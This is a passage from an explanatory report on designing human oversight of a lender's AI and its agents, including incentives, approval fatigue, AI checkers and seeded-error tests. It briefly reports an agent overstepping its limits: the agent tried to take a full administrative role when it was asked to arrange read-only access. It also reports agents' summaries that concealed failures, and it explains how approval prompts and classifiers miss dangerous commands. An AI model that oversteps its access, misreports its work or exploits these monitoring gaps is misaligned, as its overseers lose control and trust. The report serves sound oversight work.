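Managers can cancel out a time allowance by rewarding speed. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed nurses' recommendations at Cigna in a separate process from PxDx. Each month, Cigna sent its reviewing doctors a spreadsheet comparing their output. It listed a "handle time" for each kind of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce most doctors' scores by multiplying the number of cases of each kind by its handle time, adding the results and dividing by the hours worked.

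Day was slow partly because she checked the files. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip. Correcting the file helped the patient but lowered Day's score. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job. Day said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but that nobody would tell them.

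Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says the handle times were averages, not limits, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that doctors' pay did not depend on their speed. Nurses made the recommendations in this case, but a score that counts only finished cases would also discourage reviewers from checking an AI's work.

A target for agreement with the algorithm is even more direct. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that internal documents from a UnitedHealth subsidiary set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, relies on reporting by the health news site STAT. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make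 coverage decisions.

If the lender required its officers to agree with 99% of the AI's recommendations, they could change only 100 of the 10,000 it makes each month. Since 400 of the recommendations are wrong, even officers who spotted every error could correct at most a quarter of them.

Public agencies have created similar pressure. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to change a job seeker's category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, many employees issued debt notices without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume.

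### Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy

Holding people accountable reduced errors in Skitka and colleagues' 2000 experiment, but only when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

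The lender should count wrong overrides as well as missed errors. If it penalises only missed errors, an officer in doubt will overturn the AI's decision to be safe.

Giving reviewers paid time to check may work better than penalizing them for missed errors. A three-minute check was worthwhile for an officer only if a missed error would cause that officer 150 minutes of trouble. Managers could impose penalties that large, but they could instead treat the three minutes as part of the job and stop scoring speed, so that officers lose almost nothing by checking.

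Officers also need people to consult. Banks argues that an AI's apparent certainty may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice, and that good oversight also depends on contact between users and developers. Day lost contact with colleagues for a different reason, because Cigna closed its regional offices and she could no longer walk down the hall to ask a specialist. An officer who finds three strange refusals in a morning should have time to ask whether others have seen the same thing, and should have a named person to call at the software firm.

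### Protecting the person who stops the system

Stopping the AI is riskier for an officer than changing one decision, because everyone notices. Stopping it for a day creates 250 hours of extra work for the lender. Suppose an officer suspects that an update has made the AI misread incomes. If the officer is right, the AI will make 200 wrong decisions a day, and applicants will lose 20 hours on each, or 4,000 hours a day in total. If an applicant's hour counts as much as an employee's, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 250/4,000, or about 6%.

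An officer who is only 10% sure that something is wrong should therefore stop the system, even though nine out of ten such stops will prove unnecessary. If managers reprimand officers for false alarms, officers will soon wait until they are certain, and by then hundreds of applicants may have received wrong decisions. The lender should judge a stop by what the officer knew at the time.

The EDPS makes a similar point about ordinary overrides. Formal authority is not enough, because operators may hesitate to depart from a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct.

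### Moral crumple zones

Some organisations give reviewers responsibility without the means to exercise it. The anthropologist M.C. Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

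The death of Elaine Herzberg is a partial example. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The EDPS notes that, according to investigations, Vasquez was watching a television show on a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their automation complacency. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had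 cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had removed other safeguards and left Vasquez alone to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task people do badly. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's part in the crash.

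A loan officer with 86 seconds for each file is in a weaker position than Vasquez, because even full attention would not be enough. When a wrongful refusal comes to light, the lender should establish what the officer could see, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. If the officer lacked the necessary information, time or authority, whoever set the workload or approved the system is mainly responsible.

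### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

Recent evidence from medicine gives some support to Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skill needed to supervise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. The study measured how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

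| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI help may become less motivated and focused when working without it.

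The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and critics pointed out that busier doctors may have been more tired. Doctors using the AI also found adenomas less often than doctors had before it was introduced, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

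The usual remedy is regular work without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that organisations should require such practice, much as pilots have to keep flying without autopilot. But in the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations after the AI's introduction were unaided, so if the doctors' skills did decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may help only when people also find out what they missed.

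Professional experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice, though not much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions with an AI's help. When the AI displayed only a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. When it gave written reasons for its wrong answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

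The case for scheduled unaided work at the lender is therefore plausible but unproven. Ten old applications a month, at 30 minutes each, would take an officer only five hours, and the officer would get feedback from the known answers that live loans rarely provide. In any case, the lender needs people who can decide loans unaided so that they can take over when it stops the AI.

### The lender's clause

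> Before reviewing live applications, and again whenever the AI changes, each officer practises on old applications in which the AI made wrong recommendations and failed to raise warnings, and learns the right answer after each one. Each officer also decides ten old applications a month without the AI and sees the results. We employ enough officers to give every review the time that careful work took in our tests. If more applications arrive than officers can review at that pace, the extra ones wait. We set no targets for speed, for agreement with the AI or for overrides. We judge officers on accuracy, and count wrong overrides as well as missed errors. Any officer may stop the AI until the head of credit or a deputy has investigated, and we do not penalise anyone for stopping it in good faith. When a decision proves wrong, we establish whether the officer had the time, evidence and authority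 to prevent it before we assign responsibility.

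## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

The lender's loan AI gives one answer per application, and an officer can compare that answer with the file before it affects the applicant. Suppose the lender also adds an AI agent that handles contact with applicants by using tools over many steps. The agent opens a file, finds that a payslip is missing, looks up the applicant's address, writes to ask for the payslip and records the reply. If no reply comes, it closes the application.

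### What changes when an AI acts

An early mistake can spoil later steps that look correct. If the agent uses an old address, it may send an accurate letter to a stranger, who then learns about the applicant's debts. An officer who reads only the letter will find nothing wrong.

Irreversible actions, such as sending a letter, seem to be rare. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. The consequences of these actions matter more than their number, and the US bank examiners' framework also stresses consequences.

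Agents also produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, reports that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week of their agents' output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word, but a policy that promises full review of an agent's work may be impossible to carry out.

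Managing agents takes time too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that it rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions. Agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person and were bad at showing which requests were urgent. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with the same alarm. Anthropic builds and sells these agents, so its staff probably use them far more than a lender's would. Still, the waiting puts pressure on anyone who supervises agents, because every unanswered request visibly holds up work and a quick "yes" restarts it.

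Finally, information can be lost when agents pass tasks to one another. Suppose an applicant emails the lender to say that they are in hospital until the 12th. One agent reads the email but tells a second agent only that no payslip has arrived, so the second agent closes the application. An officer who supervises the second agent sees a missing payslip and a correct closing letter, and can't find the mistake without the original email.

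### The approval prompt and approval fatigue

The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the traditional version works like this:

1. The agent chooses its next action, such as changing a file or running a command.
2. The software pauses and shows the action to the user.
3. The user approves or refuses it, and can also tell the software to stop asking about actions of that kind.
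4. After an approval, the software carries out the action. The agent reads the result and chooses its next action, which may produce another prompt.

This requires the user to approve every change, so, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, nobody can start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival coding tool Cursor, likewise warn that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

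The reviewer's own trade-off in time helps explain this. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful, a careful look catches half of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through takes the reviewer two hours to repair. A careful look then saves an average of 1/500 × 0.5 × 120 minutes, or about seven seconds. Any longer check takes more time than it saves, and few people can judge an unfamiliar command in seven seconds.

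Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are presumably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when they see something large enough to have an opinion about. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. Many users also switch off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

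Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence because the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

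The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may account for part of the decline. And Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. But the catch rate is so low that it would have to be much higher in a more realistic setting before the prompts looked like a dependable safeguard. The early figure is more worrying for policy writers, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not be enough.

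### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Approval fatigue sets in within a session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that slower damage also occurs, partly because of how developers build agents.

They argue that someone who uses an agent to finish a task must also judge whether each step is safe, follow the agent's plan and foresee what might go wrong. Most interfaces show the agent's account of its work, in the agent's order, and leave the person to work out the rest. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

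The shortcuts then add to the loss of awareness and skill that Bainbridge described, which makes later oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer".

AI agents may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user feedback, including whether users approve of an agent's actions. A tired user tends to approve a confident, easily skimmed summary. If developers count that approval as success, training may produce more such summaries, even if no developer intends it, and make the next user less careful.

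Decades of experiments show that people monitor reliable automation badly, but the evidence on skill loss is weaker. The paper contains no experiment of its own. Its evidence on agents comes partly from users' own accounts, including a blog post and a Reddit thread, and it presents the feedback loop as a possibility. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people is consistent with the finding on monitoring, but a single session cannot show whether months of supervising agents make someone a worse judge.

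Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The table applies each to the lender's contact agent.

| Remedy | What the lender might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the officer decide what a letter should tell the applicant before seeing the agent's draft | Mixed. Judging first reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment but not with heart sounds |
| Decision design | Ask only about actions that need judgement, and show related changes together | Indirect. Users challenge whole plans far more often than single actions |
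| Behavioural monitoring | Watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Plausible. Some of the proposed measures are new, and their value is unknown |
| Training and exercises | Let officers experience the agent's failures, and have them write some letters unaided | Experimental support for experiencing failures; unaided practice is unproven |
| Workload and scheduling | Limit the length of approval sessions and rotate officers between tasks | Some experimental support. In a 1996 simulator study, people monitored automation better after doing the task by hand for a while |
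| Role design | Keep officers who approve letters free of targets for closing applications | Indirect. What people are accountable for affected their errors in one experiment |

Breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when reviewers are too tired to notice their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues warn that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. An officer who knows that short reviews look bad can also leave a page open for ten minutes without reading it.

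A search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Mitchell and colleagues draw this distinction in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper accepts that better tools would help, but disagrees with those who expect them to solve the problem, because tools cannot shorten a shift that is too long or supply expertise that an officer lacks.

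The most serious objection to vigilant oversight is that well-behaved agents will make it unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that such agents are coming, and that training on tired people's approvals could make things worse. The objection is still partly right. Under the break-even rule, a more reliable agent gives a reviewer less to catch in each action, so requiring approval for every action becomes harder to justify as agents improve. That doesn't mean the lender can stop reviewing the few actions that could do serious harm.

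### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

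That could be complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, explains both patterns as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. In the terms used for the lender, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

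The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and an interruption rate cannot show which is right because it doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. The users also chose how to work. People who found the agent reliable were probably more likely to reach 750 sessions, and some may just have got round to changing a default setting they had never liked.

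Whether the change is complacency depends on what people do with the attention they save. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. When the work affects other teams, Kai goes back to reviewing each item before it goes out. This division seems sensible, at least for the work Kai still reviews. Supervising four agents at once is more doubtful, because people miss automation failures most when they have other tasks to do, and anyone watching one of the agents also has the other three to watch.

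If individual approvals catch only one dangerous action in seven, the lender loses little by giving them up, though it would lose more if it put nothing in their place.

### Limits, a short list and a sample

The first replacement is a limit on what the agent can do. Security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The contact agent needs to read the files of applicants it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to read anyone else's, change a loan decision or edit bank details. This limit works even when nobody is paying attention.

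In an example Anthropic gives from inside the company, an employee asked an agent to arrange read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. If the agent had been unable to assign such roles, there would have been nothing to stop. But someone has to adjust tight limits whenever the agent's job changes, and staff who find them annoying will ask for broad exceptions.

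Next, the lender needs a short list of actions that always require a person. It should first consider whether staff can undo an action, then how much harm the action could do in the meantime. The software should sort actions by type, using fixed rules, because an agent that has misunderstood a letter may also misdescribe it. The lender can also change the category of some actions by delaying them so that they can be reversed. If standard requests for documents wait in a queue until the next morning, staff have an evening to cancel them.

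For actions outside the list, an officer can read a sample of the log afterwards. The log has to record what the agent did and which documents it used. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and they recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions.

Suppose the contact agent makes 200 requests a day. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each, approving them all takes 100 minutes. The requests fall into three groups:

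| Actions | Number a day | What the officer does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, such as opening an assigned applicant's file | 160 | Lets them run | 0 minutes |
| Reversible, such as booking a call or queuing a standard request | 36 | Checks a random 4 afterwards, at 5 minutes each | 20 minutes |
| Irreversible, such as telling an applicant that the lender has refused the loan | 4 | Reviews each one beforehand, at 15 minutes each | 60 minutes |
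| Total | 200 | | 80 minutes |

The officer saves 20 minutes a day, but the more important change is that each of the day's four irreversible actions now gets 15 minutes of the officer's time instead of 30 seconds.

Fifteen minutes is enough for the officer to open the file, read the applicant's emails and notice the one about the hospital. No experiment has tested this arrangement, and the low catch rate among testers who had seen few prompts is a reason not to rely on extra time alone. The officer should review these letters as they would a loan decision, by reading the evidence first and recording a judgement before seeing the agent's draft.

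The daily sample finds faults that recur but misses most isolated ones, so it is acceptable only for actions that the lender can put right. The officer checks 4 of the agent's 36 reversible actions each day, which gives a single wrong booking about an 11% chance of being checked. If the agent makes the same mistake in three of those 36 actions every day, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 31% in one day and 84% over five days. Because finding a recurring fault this way can take days, a fault that would do real damage within a week belongs on the short list.

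Letting 160 actions run without review is safe only because the agent's access is narrow. An agent that could open all customers' files would create a privacy risk even if it only read them.

The arrangement also shows how many agents an officer can supervise. An officer with six hours a day for this work could oversee four such agents, which would take 320 minutes. A lender that bought ten would need 800 minutes of review a day, more than two officers could provide. If it hired no more officers, the 15 minutes would soon shrink back towards 30 seconds.

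### Stopping an agent

Unlike the loan AI, which leaves only undecided applications when it is stopped, an agent can leave tasks half done. For example, it may have promised an applicant a call that nobody will make. The lender therefore needs a list of each agent's open tasks and an officer to take them over.

Overseers should also be able to stop only as much work as a problem requires. An officer who sees one bad letter should be able to cancel that letter. If the agent is sending the same bad letter to everyone, the officer needs to pause the agent, and if a shared address database is wrong, the lender has to pause every agent that uses it. If the only option is to stop everything, an officer will hesitate to use it for a small problem.

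People are often too slow to be the only trigger for stopping an agent. If a fault makes the agent send one letter a minute and an officer notices after 20 minutes, 20 applicants have received it. A cap of ten letters an hour would halve that, and would also protect applicants when nobody is on duty. Similarly, when Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. A run of blocked actions suggests that something unusual is happening, so it is a good time to involve a person.

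The people who receive the letters may notice a fault first. If an applicant tries to report getting a stranger's letter, but the only reply address leads back to the agent, the officer may not hear about it. Every message should include a way to reach a person with the authority to stop the agent.

### A second AI as the checker

Another AI can check the agent's actions before they take effect. It can read all 200 requests without getting tired. In August 2026, Anthropic made this kind of check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A separate model, called a classifier, lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It is designed never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending confidential material outside the organisation.

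Testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had let through. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

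The lender also needs to know how often a checker blocks sound actions. If it does so often, officers will have to review all of those actions, and approval fatigue will return. An 89% catch rate also doesn't make a checker safe to leave alone with irreversible actions, since the classifier let through 110 of the dangerous commands that testers had also approved. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, built cases to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these cases at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

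AI checkers can also defer to other software, much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in computer code, with notes from a program that analyses code automatically. The experiment used 11 model configurations and 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. Some of the notes were false, either reporting a safety check that was missing (a false assurance) or reporting a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm).

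False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because a model that read one looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models accepted the assurances without testing them. This resembles the omission errors that people make when an automated aid raises no alarm, except that the models were explicitly told that all was well.

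At the lender, a checker might read a note from a document scanner that an applicant's address has been confirmed. The checker may then approve the letter without comparing the address with the latest bank statement, even if the note is wrong. A note that the address looks doubtful would probably prompt it to compare the two. The lender should therefore worry more about its tools' confirmations than about their warnings.

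Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help, much as in the experiments on people. The best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study covers only single functions of code, so the size of the effect may be quite different for letters and loan files.

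An AI checker is thus useful for filtering the many routine actions that no officer would read properly. However, it cannot be held accountable to an applicant for a wrong letter, and it may miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if both use the same model or read the same faulty record.

### Autonomy tiers and official guidance

An organisation with many agents needs a way to decide which controls each one gets. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed sorting agents into four tiers by how much they do without a person, and matching the controls to the tier. The proposal is voluntary and is not a NIST document.

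A lender might define four similar tiers. An agent in the lowest tier would only draft messages for officers to send. In the second, it would act after an officer approved each action. In the third, it would act alone except for a short list of actions, as the contact agent does. In the highest, it would always act alone, while an officer reviewed samples and overall results.

Tiers help the head of credit keep track of which agents exist and who is responsible for them. They are less helpful for designing the review, because one agent's actions can differ from each other more than two agents do. The contact agent belongs in the highest tier when it opens a file and in the second when it sends a refusal. If the lender gave the whole agent one label, it would either have to approve file openings or leave refusals unchecked. The lender should use the tier to limit what the agent may do alone,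 and still sort the agent's actions by the review they need.

NIST's guidance on agents is recent and mostly about security. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for incidents to reporting them. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it notes that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

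Several of the practices suit a lender, including giving agents only the access they need, telling them clearly where their task ends, monitoring for unexpected activity, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and checks on containment before an agent resumes work. In a simple drill, the lender could pause the contact agent for a morning and see whether officers can find and finish its open tasks.

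The document distinguishes near-misses from "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules. The lender therefore has a reason to record letters that an officer stopped in time, since these reveal a weakness before it harms an applicant.

NIST has also begun a blog series on agents' identity and permissions. The second part, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. An agent's identity affects accountability. If the contact agent works through an officer's account, the log will show that the officer sent every letter, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards which ones a person read.

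### The lender's clause

The contact agent works under its own account and reads only the files of applicants assigned to it. It cannot change a loan decision, an applicant's bank details or its own permissions. It may book calls without approval. It may also queue standard document requests, which go out the next morning unless an officer cancels them. An officer must approve any message that refuses credit, makes or changes an offer, closes an application, or answers a complaint or an account of hardship. The officer reads the file and records what the applicant should be told before reviewing the agent's draft. Fixed rules in the software, not the agent, determine which actions need an officer. Each working day an officer checks a random sample of the agent's other actions against the original documents. A second AI may block an action or send it to an officer, but it does not replace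 an officer's approval. It also checks other tools' claims against the documents. The software pauses the agent if it exceeds its hourly message limit or if the second AI blocks three actions in a row. Any officer may cancel a message or pause the agent, and a named officer then takes over its open tasks. Every message tells the applicant how to reach a person. We add agents only when we have enough officers to review their work at the pace our tests support.

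## Testing whether the oversight works

Several of the lender's clauses depend on tests of its own reviewers. These tests have to measure how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch and how many good recommendations they wrongly change, which ordinary records don't show. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect tests under the EU's AI Act to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. They doubt that checklists alone would serve the Act's aim of reducing risk, but experiments need people who know how to run studies with users. The lender already holds thousands of old applications it can use in such experiments.

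### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A rate of 1%, or 100 of the month's 10,000 applications, could mean that the AI was wrong 100 times and the reviewers found every error, leaving no wrong decisions. It could also mean that the AI was wrong 400 times and the reviewers, who approve almost everything, changed 100 applications more or less at random. They would then have corrected 4 errors and created 96, leaving 492 wrong decisions.

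With an AI error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*,

override rate = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

The lender's software records only the left-hand side, and many combinations of values on the right produce the same figure. If the lender also knows *e*, it can calculate the largest share of errors its reviewers could be catching. At a 4% error rate, reviewers who override 1% of recommendations can catch at most a quarter of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, applies this logic to conclude that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it.

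A low override rate can reveal poor review, but it can't confirm that review works. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, software that Spanish police use to judge how much danger someone faces from domestic violence. External auditors found that officers departed from its advice only 5% of the time. That is a reason to investigate, but nobody can tell whether the officers disagreed too rarely without knowing how often the system was wrong.

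### Measures that separate skill from deference

To calculate the catch rate and the false override rate, the lender needs cases with known right answers, because the first is a share of the AI's wrong recommendations and the second a share of its right ones. These two rates describe the result of a review but not its cause. A reviewer may miss an error through not recognising it, or may recognise it and give in. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two further measures that help to distinguish these. Both require the person's answer before and after seeing the AI's:

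- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the person stayed right / all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong
- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

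Neither fraction includes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) explains that such agreement doesn't clearly show reliance.

Suppose the lender's officers decide 600 old applications, see the AI's answers and may then revise their own. The AI is wrong in 100. The officers first decide 85 of those 100 correctly but keep their correct answer in 30, so their RSR is 35% (30 of 85) and their catch rate is 30% (30 of 100). On the other 500 applications, they are wrong at first in 75 and switch to the right answer in 65, so their RAIR is 87% (65 of 75). They stay wrong in the remaining 10, so their false override rate is 2% (10 of 500).

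Those are the rates at which reviewing every application does net harm, but now the lender can see why. The officers recognised most of the errors and then deferred to the AI, so locking their first answers might help, while a course on reading payslips probably wouldn't. Another team might decide only 35 of the 100 correctly at first and keep 30. Its catch rate is also 30%, but its RSR is 86%, and it needs training or better evidence. (On the lender's new screen, officers can't revise a locked answer. There the same fractions describe whether the second officer upholds the first officer's right answers and corrects the wrong ones.)

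A single accuracy score can hide such differences. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' study, explanations affected how often people switched to correct AI advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice (RSR).

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Twenty of the studies used novices, so researchers have little experience applying these measures to professionals. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that asking people how much they trust an AI does not reveal whether they rely on it appropriately, so the lender shouldn't substitute a staff survey for a test.

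### Building and placing seeded errors

False overrides are fairly easy to find in live work, because the lender knows which recommendations its officers changed and can have a panel reread them. Missed errors are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of correct confirmations. To measure the catch rate, the lender can use seeded errors, which are cases it adds to the review queue knowing that the AI's output is wrong.

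The test starts with closed applications. Two experienced officers decide each one separately, with plenty of time, and the lender keeps the ones they agree on. It then attaches a wrong recommendation to each, preferably one that the AI made on a similar file. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) offers a useful model, although the reviewers it tested were AI systems. It listed 62 types of error and planted 100 errors in research papers, ten in each. It did this by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, because a careful reviewer should also notice missing information. At the lender, a test file might lack the page of a bank statement that shows the rent. Other files should contain a false payslip with no fraud warning, to measure omission errors.

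The errors planted in the test should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Officers who catch 80% of the wrong approvals but only 40% of the wrong refusals are protecting the lender better than its applicants, and an average of 60% would not show that.

Before launch, the officers work through the seeds in a practice queue, mixed with sound recommendations so that the lender can also count false overrides. After launch, the software adds seeds to the live queue as fictional applicants. It must never attach a false recommendation to a live application, because missing it would harm a real person. It must also block every outside effect of a seed, including letters, payments and credit checks. If an officer tries to call the applicant's employer, the software should reveal the seed and count the attempt separately, since the officer has noticed something but hasn't yet decided the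 case. The lender removes the seeds from its lending statistics.

After the officer submits a decision, the screen reveals the seed and shows the evidence that contradicted the AI. It should never identify an application as genuine before the officer decides, because the officer might then relax.

Seeds can also test several safeguards together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of deliberately planted flaws in their agents' work that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Suppose the lender plants 100 wrong letters among its contact agent's drafts. The second AI blocks 80, and officers stop 5 of the other 20. Together they stop 85%, which may seem good, but the officers stopped only a quarter of the wrong letters that reached them. The paper also proposes timing each stage, from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, the human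 review and the repair. Speed matters because correctly diagnosing a wrong letter two days after it goes to a stranger does little good.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose officers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors. Their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 seeds would have given a slightly different result. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, its limits are

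(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

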